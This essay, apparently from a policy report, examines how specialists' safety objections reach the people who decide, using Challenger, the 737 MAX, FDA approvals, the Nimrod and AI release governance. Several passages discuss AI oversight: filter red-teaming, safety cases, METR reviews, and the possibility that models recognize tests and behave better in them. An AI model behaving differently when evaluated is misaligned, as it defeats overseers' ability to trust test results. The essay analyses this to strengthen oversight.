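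Thiokol's managers heard their engineers' objection at length and clearly overruled it. The NASA officials with the final say did not overrule the engineers in this way. The head of the shuttle program, the launch director and two others testified that they hadn't known Thiokol had objected. The director of Hardy's center knew that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching, but had heard that the matter was settled.

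Hardy's promise gave Thiokol something close to a veto, but the veto failed because NASA's managers could argue with the people who held it. An AI executive who promises never to release a model over the testers' objections could get around the promise in the same way, by pressing the testers until they withdraw their objections, and the record would then show that everyone agreed.

A second contractor, Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, had doubts that morning about ice on the launch pad. It told NASA that it could not assure that flying was safe. Rockwell's executives thought they had made it clear that they didn't support the launch, but NASA's managers took the statement as a caveat. The commission found Rockwell's position too ambiguous to count as advice against launching. The ice played no part in the accident. Because this kind of wording can be misunderstood, testers who say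 they "can't rule out" a danger should probably also say whether they would release the model.

### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. Many people believed that managers knew the danger and put the schedule first.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejects that account in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she expected to find misconduct but changed her mind after reading the original documents. She argues that the managers followed NASA's rules and made a mistake. By her account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the O-rings but no catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe said nothing on the call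 because, under NASA's customs, he had no turn to speak.

She attributes the mistake to the *normalization of deviance*. The designers had expected no O-ring damage. When some appeared, engineers and managers studied it, found a local cause and decided the risk was acceptable. When the next incident was slightly worse, they compared it with the last one instead of with the original design. Over several years they came to accept damage that would have alarmed them at the start.

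In 1985 NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of the O-rings, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. His superiors did not know about the restriction or the waivers. That December Thiokol asked NASA to close its file on the problem, although a fix was still a long way off. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, had written to the company's project director to request this, and he told the Presidential Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

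Vaughan argues persuasively that nobody thought they were risking seven lives to keep to a schedule. Mulloy's explanation for not telling his superiors also supports her. He saw no violation to report, because no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints. But following the rules didn't make the decision reasonable. Mulloy and Hardy knew that the contractor's engineers had advised against launching, and they could have asked what those engineers thought after the break.

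If Vaughan is right, punishing reckless managers would prevent few accidents like this one, because the managers don't see themselves as reckless. NASA required rigorous numbers both to recommend a launch and to oppose one. Vaughan suggests keeping that standard for recommendations to launch, but letting the intuition of the people closest to the hardware be enough to stop a launch in unfamiliar conditions.

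AI companies could drift in the same way. If each new model is slightly harder to monitor than the one before, a committee that compares each model only with its predecessor may approve them all. The committee would do better to compare each model with a limit it wrote down several models ago.

### Objections that never became a decision

Before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, engineers never got the pictures they needed to assess the damage. Spaceflight Now reports that investigators counted three requests for pictures and at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage. The investigators' report, published by NASA, found that the manager who led the mission's decision meetings mostly asked what the foam strike meant for the next flight. She had looked up the earlier argument that foam loss was safe and called it "lousy", but she hadn't challenged it at the meeting where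 managers accepted it.

The Boeing 737 MAX case involved both overruling and silence. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the congressional finding that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that several career officials had documented examples of this.

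Those examples don't explain the crashes, because the main ones concerned the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection on another Boeing plane, the 787. The FAA's specialists had little chance to object to MCAS because they didn't know enough about it.

The FAA relied on about 1,500 Boeing employees to represent it inside the company. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), several of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, although federal guidelines assumed a response within four. The pilot had called the result "catastrophic". None of these representatives told the FAA, because no rule required them to. Another representative questioned whether MCAS might activate repeatedly, as it did in both 737 MAX crashes. Boeing found no real violation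 of its requirements and made minor adjustments, and the FAA never heard about the concern.

Democratic staff wrote the report, but some of its evidence comes from Boeing and the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% said they didn't report concerns because they believed nobody would address them. One complained that industry kept "going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to answer. However, 71% of respondents said their immediate manager supported safety, which suggests the problem was higher up.

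### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

The FDA's staff reviewers spend months examining a drug company's data and often redo its analyses. For some products, the agency also asks a committee of outside experts to vote in public. The vote isn't binding, and the senior official in charge can overrule both the committee and the staff.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019, *Milbank Quarterly*) studied 376 FDA advisory committee meetings that held votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA's final action went against the committee 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases the agency was stricter than its advisers. It was more likely to disagree with a divided committee.

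Daval and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Health Forum*, seem to find the opposite for drugs between 2010 and 2021. The FDA approved a new drug 142 of the 147 times a committee voted for it, and 20 of the 60 times a committee voted against it. So 20 of the FDA's 25 departures from committee votes favored the company.

The two studies counted different decisions. Zhang and colleagues included medical devices and safety actions such as new warnings, and found that disagreement was more common on safety actions than on approvals. The figures from Daval and colleagues cover only first approvals of drugs, which are the closest equivalent to releasing a new AI model. On those decisions, the FDA rarely blocked a drug its advisers supported but fairly often approved one they opposed.

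Neither study shows how often less-informed officials overrule specialists. Committee members usually know the medicine well but see far less of the evidence than the staff do, so an official who rejects their vote may be siding with better-informed staff. The studies also don't measure whether the departures turned out well, and individual cases are more useful for judging that.

### Three approvals over objections

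Eteplirsen is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. People with the disease lack a protein called dystrophin. The drug's main trial had 12 patients. Eteplirsen appeared to raise dystrophin to less than 1% of normal, and the FDA's reviewers didn't think that was likely to help anyone. In April 2016 the FDA's advisory committee agreed with them by 7 votes to 6.

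Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, approved eteplirsen that September. She accepted that the increase was small but judged it reasonably likely to help, the legal standard for an early approval. Ellis Unger, a senior official who sided with the reviewers, called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo" and appealed to the commissioner, who deferred to Woodcock. An internal board that examined the dispute noted her concern that the manufacturer, Sarepta, might not be able to afford more research without an approval, a concern that may be humane but isn't evidence that the drug works.

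Eight years later, Sarepta still hadn't finished the trial meant to confirm eteplirsen's benefit. In November 2025 it reported that a trial of two related drugs, which the FDA had approved on similar grounds, had missed its main goal. That result lends some support to the reviewers' doubts, though the trial didn't test eteplirsen directly.

The specialists were split over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The company had stopped two large trials early because they seemed bound to fail, but a later analysis found a benefit in only one of them. The FDA's clinical reviewers viewed the drug favorably, but its statistical reviewers disagreed. When the agency asked its advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten said no and one was uncertain.

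The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, on the ground that the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. The agency had never asked the committee about that argument, and three advisers resigned. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024, for what it described as business reasons, before a new trial could show whether it worked. By then, a similar drug, lecanemab, had slowed patients' decline by 27% in a large trial, although the absolute difference was small. The officials therefore had better reason to rely on amyloid than it seemed in 2021, even though nobody showed that aducanumab itself worked.

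Peter Marks, who headed the FDA's center for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled his staff twice on Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In June 2023 he approved it for children aged four and five. The FDA's advisers had favored approval by 8 votes to 6, but the staff had not. That October, a larger trial missed its main goal. Marks pointed to better results on secondary measures, such as how quickly children could stand up, and in June 2024 he extended the approval to most patients, including those who could no longer walk, although his reviewers objected again.

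By mid-2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after the treatment. In November the FDA added its most serious type of warning and withdrew the approval for patients who can't walk.

The staff hadn't predicted those deaths. Their main objection was that the company hadn't shown the treatment worked. That objection still mattered, because a treatment with no proven benefit can't justify a serious risk. AI testers may be in the same position when they say they don't trust an evaluation. They can say that the company has less evidence of safety than it thinks, even though they can't name the harm.

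### Refusals and restrictions

Vinay Prasad took over from Marks in May 2025 and soon overruled the staff in the other direction, toward restriction. The FDA's career reviewers had supported broad use of new Covid vaccines from Novavax and Moderna, but Prasad limited both to people aged 65 and over and to younger people with a condition that raised their risk. In memos the agency later released, he argued that the benefit to healthy younger people was uncertain now that most had some immunity.

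Some of that disagreement was about values, since Prasad and the reviewers could agree on the data and still differ on how much proof a vaccine for healthy 30-year-olds needs. It is also hard to learn who was right, as it is when an AI model is blocked.

In February 2026, the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine. The news site STAT reported that Prasad had overruled career staff who were ready to start the review. About a week later, the agency reversed itself after Moderna agreed to do another study in older people. The refusal may have led to a useful study, but Prasad could presumably have asked for one without refusing to review the application.

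Within a year, two heads of the same center overruled its staff, one to approve more than the staff advised and the other to approve less. The views of the person in charge therefore seem to explain the decisions better than a flaw in how the staff assess evidence.

### Which features do AI releases share?

| Case | What the decider did | Specialists' evidence | Pressure on the decider | When the result became clear |
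|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Launched over objections | Sound but not quantified | An important customer | About a minute after launch |
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | Approved over objections | Strong: a tiny effect in a tiny trial | Families, and a company short of money | Still unclear after eight years |
| Aducanumab, 2021 | Approved over objections | Split | Patients with few other options | Never, for this drug |
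| Elevidys, 2024 | Widened use over objections | Strong: a larger trial missed its main goal | Families with few other options | Partly, within about a year |
| Covid vaccines, 2025 | Restricted use that staff supported | Good on safety, weaker on the benefit to healthy people | A health secretary critical of the vaccines | Probably never |

The table leaves out Columbia and MCAS because no specialist's finding in either case reached someone who then rejected it. Like the earlier table of AI cases, it can't show how often specialists are right.

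Like Boisjoly, AI testers often have a few worrying observations and are concerned about conditions nobody has tested. If a committee asks them to quantify the danger, they may have to say they can't, as he did. On paper, most AI companies require evidence that a model is safe enough, as NASA did for launches. But the burden of proof can shift during one meeting, and Lund didn't notice until days later that it had shifted in his.

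Like Boeing's representatives, many AI testers work for the company whose product they are testing. An AI company's chief executive has a greater conflict of interest than Woodcock or Marks, who didn't profit from the drugs they approved. Unlike AI companies, which rarely publish staff dissent, the FDA published much of it, so outsiders could compare the objections with what happened later.

AI companies may be better placed to correct a mistaken release. The FDA could restrict Elevidys after the deaths, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it within hours of noticing a problem. That makes releasing a model over specialists' objections easier to defend when the likely harm is gradual and visible, but it doesn't help much if the first sign of trouble is a catastrophe, as it was with Challenger.

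Mulloy took comfort from 24 successful flights. An AI executive who has released several models over testers' doubts without visible harm may feel the same way, and should check whether the problems testers reported got worse with each release.

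## Can a safety case carry specialist evidence to the people who decide?

A good safety case lets a chief executive check the testers' reasoning without repeating their tests. But it helps only if someone reads it looking for mistakes, and one notorious British safety case passed through several organizations without anyone doing that.

A safety case has to set out a claim, the evidence for it, and why the evidence supports it. One could have helped the chief executive in the Kestrel example, who saw only a one-page summary, and Roger Boisjoly, who couldn't put a number on his worry about Challenger's O-rings. Britain has long required safety cases for nuclear plants. It extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

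### A safety case for Kestrel

Suppose the company wants to offer Kestrel to fifty vetted laboratories. The main claim in its safety case is that this release carries an acceptably low risk of helping a beginner make a known biological threat. For that to happen, a beginner would have to get access to Kestrel, get past its misuse filter, and receive help good enough to succeed. The company argues that each step is unlikely:

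| Claim | Evidence | What a reviewer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners can't get access | A list of fifty vetted laboratories, each with its own login | Can the laboratories let other people use Kestrel? |
| The filter blocks dangerous requests | Red-teamers made 300 attempts, and none succeeded | Is the filter on for every customer? |
| Kestrel couldn't help a beginner enough | It passed 58% of the tasks, against a line of 60% | What happened in the tasks it failed? |

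Asking the last question requires no knowledge of biology. An honest answer would include the 40 tasks that Kestrel abandoned and the testers' view that its true score was about 63%.

The evidence about the filter may be accurate and still not support the claim. If one attack in a hundred worked, red-teamers who made 300 attempts would still have a 5% chance of seeing none succeed. An attacker allowed 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So the company also needs to show that it closes accounts after a few suspicious requests.

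A reviewer can also look for a missing claim. Nothing in the table deals with somebody stealing Kestrel and running it without the filter.

Even a question as basic as whether the filter is on is worth asking. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the bioweapon filters on contractor chats had been off for eleven months. Tests measure how well a filter works when it is running, so even excellent results wouldn't have revealed the problem.

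The reviewer can answer all of these questions without reading 400 transcripts. A lawyer who knows the launch plan could notice that the company has argued only for a release to vetted laboratories, while the sales team is promising Kestrel to everyone. OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports can help in a similar way. But a reviewer who checks only the reasoning still has to trust the evidence. If the graders mistook a workable protocol for a harmless one, the safety case would look just as convincing.

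### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a team at the Ministry of Defence. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

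The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He called the one that BAE and the ministry produced "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", often with little more than a recommendation to do further work. When it presented the job as finished, it didn't tell the ministry how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The defense company QinetiQ was supposed to be the independent adviser, but it supported BAE's work without reading the reports. The ministry's team then accepted the safety case.

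A reviewer could have counted the open hazards without knowing anything about aircraft fires. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as finding problems with "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, not just the Nimrod's. He wanted them to be shorter and easier to understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases". In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, he recalled that he had also recommended discouraging the constant use of PowerPoint, which Columbia's investigators would probably have supported.

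### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, later said that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the format itself discourages such thinking. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and she objects that people who set out to make that argument are prone to *confirmation bias*, looking for evidence that supports the conclusion and overlooking evidence against it. She would have them try to show that the system is unsafe.

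Given the same transcripts, someone who has to show that Kestrel is below the threshold can stop at the 58% score, while someone who has to show that it is above the threshold will read the failed runs and find the abandoned tasks.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists another of Leveson's criticisms, that engineers often write the safety case after they have designed the system. By then it's expensive to change the design. The equivalent for an AI model is a safety case that the company starts in the week before launch, when a serious objection would mean telling customers about a delay.

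Reasoning can also go wrong without any bias. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues looked for fallacies in real safety cases, including ones for air traffic control and a nuclear waste repository. They found arguments that left out important evidence, generalized from too few examples or drew a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. Concluding that Kestrel's filter works in every language would be the same sort of mistake if all 300 attacks on it were in English.

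Some arguments against safety cases are weaker. Leveson wrote that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a consultant, disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, so comparing its accident rate with those of other industries can't show that safety cases made it more dangerous.

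A bad safety case doesn't prove the system is dangerous either. In a mailing-list exchange, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), one safety engineer pointed out that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the argument for them has many flaws. The Nimrod flew for decades. A later reviewer who finds a flaw in Kestrel's safety case therefore has a reason to ask for more evidence, but hasn't shown that the testers were wrong to clear the model.

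It isn't clear whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, found little empirical evidence that they deliver their promised benefits. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry, but reject objections that assume engineers always write the case at the end. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), Sujan, Habli and Kelly compared practice in six British industries with a view to using safety cases in hospitals. They suggest that hospitals use safety cases to lay out the risks rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

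### Putting the objections in writing

The usual reply to Leveson is that the authors should record the best objections to each claim, along with what they did about them. Kestrel's safety case might include this entry:

- Objection: Kestrel abandoned 40 tasks without an error, so its score may be too low.
- Response: the testers reran 20 of these tasks with more time, and Kestrel finished 11.
- Result: if the other 20 are similar, the score is 63.5%, and the company should treat the threshold as reached.

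The entry lets the committee check "about half," which was otherwise only a tester's impression. It also makes the objection harder to lose, because removing it means deleting a numbered item that other people have seen.

Authors can also state how confident they are in each claim, and why. Suppose the company estimates that each of Kestrel's three protections has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if a single mistake would defeat all three, the chance could be as high as 10%. If the safety case gives only the three separate figures, the reviewer has to guess whether the combined risk is closer to 0.1% or 10%.

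Many safety engineers also want an independent person to challenge the argument. The Nimrod nominally had an independent adviser, but this works only if the challenger reads the documents and can reject the argument. A company could ask its challenger to list the most serious weaknesses they found, which would be hard to do without reading the safety case.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Proposals to use safety cases for AI go back at least to 2024, when Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four groups: it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. That year, the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, helped develop a template for arguing that a model can't give much help with cyberattacks. Arguments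 that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm are fairly easy to test, but they stop working as models improve. Companies then have to rely on claims about safeguards and the model's intentions, which are harder for any reviewer to check.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are probably the closest a leading AI company has come to publishing safety cases. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic bases its assessment of misalignment (models acting against what people want) on eight numbered claims and includes a section on the argument's limitations.

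One of the eight claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. The company cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. From each of these, it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can support the stronger claim of "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness.

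The alignment tests and the experience with earlier models may well share a weakness. If models recognize tests and behave better in them, the tests are less reassuring, and so is some of that experience. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations, so a reviewer can ask how much of the argument would still hold if it were true.

A developer can list a problem in a safety case without dealing with it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole 186-page document and was grateful for how much Anthropic disclosed, but his *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) complains that the company concedes objections without changing its conclusions. An objection can be real and still too small to change a conclusion, but the developer should then explain why.

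### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. The practice began with a pilot in 2025, when Anthropic published its own assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models, with an internal review and a review by METR. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

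In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's confidence came partly from evidence that wasn't in the report. But a safety case is supposed to let a reader reach the conclusion from the document alone. A director who had only the report would have been right to be less confident than METR was.

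In May, METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. That section covers the risk that AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI until people lose control of it. METR (2026) concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's assessment that this risk was low. Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR had found in its own research that it is hard to get accurate answers from such surveys. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also objected that the argument didn't consider that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

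Anthropic's argument addressed full automation, but the danger could arrive before that point. A good reviewer can catch this kind of mistake without redoing any tests. Anthropic planned to change its report in response, and METR updated its review to account for those changes.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible.

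METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

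The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but like Kestrel's one-page summary, it left out the uncertainty. Numbered claims don't prevent this if the writers remove the uncertainty before anyone outside reads them.

### What redaction takes away

METR also published a broader study that week, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might help a less careful company do the same.

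Redaction still limits the objections a reader can raise. If Kestrel's company published its three claims but withheld the test results, an outsider could still notice that the argument leaves out theft. But the outsider couldn't ask about the abandoned tasks or calculate what can be concluded from 300 failed attacks. They also couldn't tell whether the company had overlooked an objection or answered it in a passage it removed.

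METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. More readers would help most with evidence like this, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. METR is better placed to judge than they are, but people already relied on well-informed reviewers before they had safety cases.

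A reviewer can limit the damage by describing what is missing. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, went further by stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can then treat the published argument as roughly complete.

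An unredacted review isn't necessarily more informative than a redacted one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that section of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so the public got all of it in October. However, the reviewers had relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had better access for its November review, which was much deeper, but the public got only part of it.

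Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Congress should want to see METR's full assessment, and endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That might give legislators the evidence, but they would still need help to interpret it.

### Can anyone judge these arguments?

Nobody seems to have tested how well people judge safety cases for AI. The closest evidence is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals for safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from questions that might have motivated 93 human-written ones.

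Four researchers each scored every proposal alone from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. The preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion, and even then it was 68%.

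The researchers then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, someone with strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did reliably better than chance.

The 77% figure therefore comes from comparisons that somebody found clear. A release committee probably most needs a second opinion on close comparisons, where these researchers hardly agreed.

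There are good reasons not to apply the numbers directly to safety cases. Choosing the more promising experiment is different from deciding whether an argument is sound. No one knows which proposals would have turned out best, so the 77% measures agreement rather than accuracy. With only 92 pairs, the best model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. A committee that spent a week on one safety case might do much better.

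Baig and colleagues also analyzed recordings of the discussions to see why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Clearer writing and better references could prevent many of these disagreements. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. A safety case can't settle disagreements like these, though it can show committee members when they disagree about a forecast rather than a test result.

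The AI models erred differently, by putting too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question it had been written for, even though their instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. An AI reviewer with this habit might approve a safety case because every required section has been filled in.

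Anthropic already publishes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. A model may well be good at spotting miscounted figures or unsupported claims. But based on these results, a committee shouldn't give much weight to the model's opinion of whether the whole argument is convincing.

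## Do boards, outside assessors and governments know enough to use a veto well?

Boards, outside assessors and governments mostly don't know enough yet, because they all depend on the company for information. Directors hear about a model from the executives who want to release it, outside assessors see only what their agreements allow, and US officials see a model only if its developer offers it to them. They all have less to gain from a launch than the chief executive does, but it is hard to give them better information without making them less independent.

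### Who sits on OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was well informed but had little independence. The board set it up in May 2024 with nine members (OpenAI, 2024). Three were outside directors, and the other six were Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five of his senior staff, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science. These six knew the tests well, but they would have been reviewing their own work.

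That September the SSC became a committee of four directors, without Altman (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*) or his staff. According to the newsletter Obsolete, only two of the five technical heads still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI by the following April. A former employee told the newsletter that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" even inside the company. If staff couldn't find out what OpenAI had promised and whether it had kept those promises, a director who visits for meetings would find it even harder.

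The new chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has studied how to break the safeguards on language models. Another member, Paul Nakasone, is a retired general who ran US Cyber Command. The other two were a technology executive and a lawyer. So the committee could ask good questions about hacking, but all four would have had to rely on somebody else for the biology questions raised by Kestrel, the invented model from earlier.

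They also rely on management for evidence. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and see what that board learns about safety decisions. This access helps only if management has told the board about the problem. It wouldn't have helped with Kestrel's abandoned tasks, because word of them never reached a board.

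A committee with its own researchers could have one of them read the 400 transcripts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about the SSC, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff". OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether the committee can.

The committee's independence has limits too. It belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, but most of the foundation's directors, though not Kolter, also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

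### What the committee has done with its power

In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

He also testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback.

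Those two requests might be the blocking vetoes that are otherwise missing from the public record, or the committee might have been backing specialists who were already worried. Nobody has said which models were involved or what the testers thought of them. The lack of pushback is just as hard to interpret, since management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

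The requests for more data are more encouraging. Unlike a director who simply votes no, one who asks what happened in the failed tasks learns something that improves the eventual decision, though asking may delay the launch by a few days.

It isn't clear what part the SSC played in the release of GPT-6 Astra. Neither of the safety announcements OpenAI published that week mentions the committee. The SSC may still have reviewed the model, but outsiders can't tell from the announcements whether the directors responsible for safety agreed to the release of the company's first Critical model.

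Not For Private Gain also cites the Hugging Face break-in as a warning sign that the nonprofit may not be overseeing the company independently enough. It happened during testing, before there was any release to veto, so directors who first look closely at a model when it is ready to launch would have been too late.

### Paul Christiano joins

Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, needs much less help with the technical material. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

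Christiano is also unusually worried for a company director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He called these rough statements of belief, not the output of a model. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

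This makes him more likely to notice a weak argument for releasing a model, and perhaps more likely to block a model that is fine to release. His appointment does more to address the committee's lack of skill than its lack of evidence. If a briefing omits the abandoned tasks, he won't see them either, though his expertise in alignment may make him quicker to ask why the briefing has no section on failures.

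Christiano's independence also came up in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, where readers asked about the restrictive agreement that OpenAI used to have departing employees sign. He confirmed that he had signed it, disputed one reader's account of what it meant, and said he owned no OpenAI shares. Almost anyone who knows OpenAI's methods this well will have some past connection with the company or its competitors. Christiano advised outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which presumably means they should not put much weight on his presence on the board.

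### Why a stricter board may hear less

Appointing tougher directors can leave a board less informed. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira model a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also gives the board more reason to interfere. If the board is likely to interfere, the chief executive may share less.

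Suppose Kestrel's chief executive learns of a flaw. The directors' advice on fixing it would save the company $10 million, but a delayed launch would cost it $50 million. A lenient board would delay one launch in ten, at an average cost of $5 million, so the chief executive reports the flaw. A strict board would delay four in ten, at an average cost of $20 million, so the chief executive keeps quiet. Over 100 such flaws, the lenient board would delay ten launches, while the strict board would delay none because it would never hear about the flaws.

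The strict board does better if it has another source of information. If an outside assessor reports 30% of the flaws to it, the board delays 12 launches. If the directors also punish concealment, and each discovery costs the chief executive more than about $13 million, the chief executive is better off telling them everything. The board then delays 40 launches, even though the assessor finds no more flaws than before.

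These figures are invented, and Adams and Ferreira were asking which board is best for shareholders. People outside the company might gladly give up some good business advice for tougher oversight, but a tough board doesn't help them if it never hears about the flaws.

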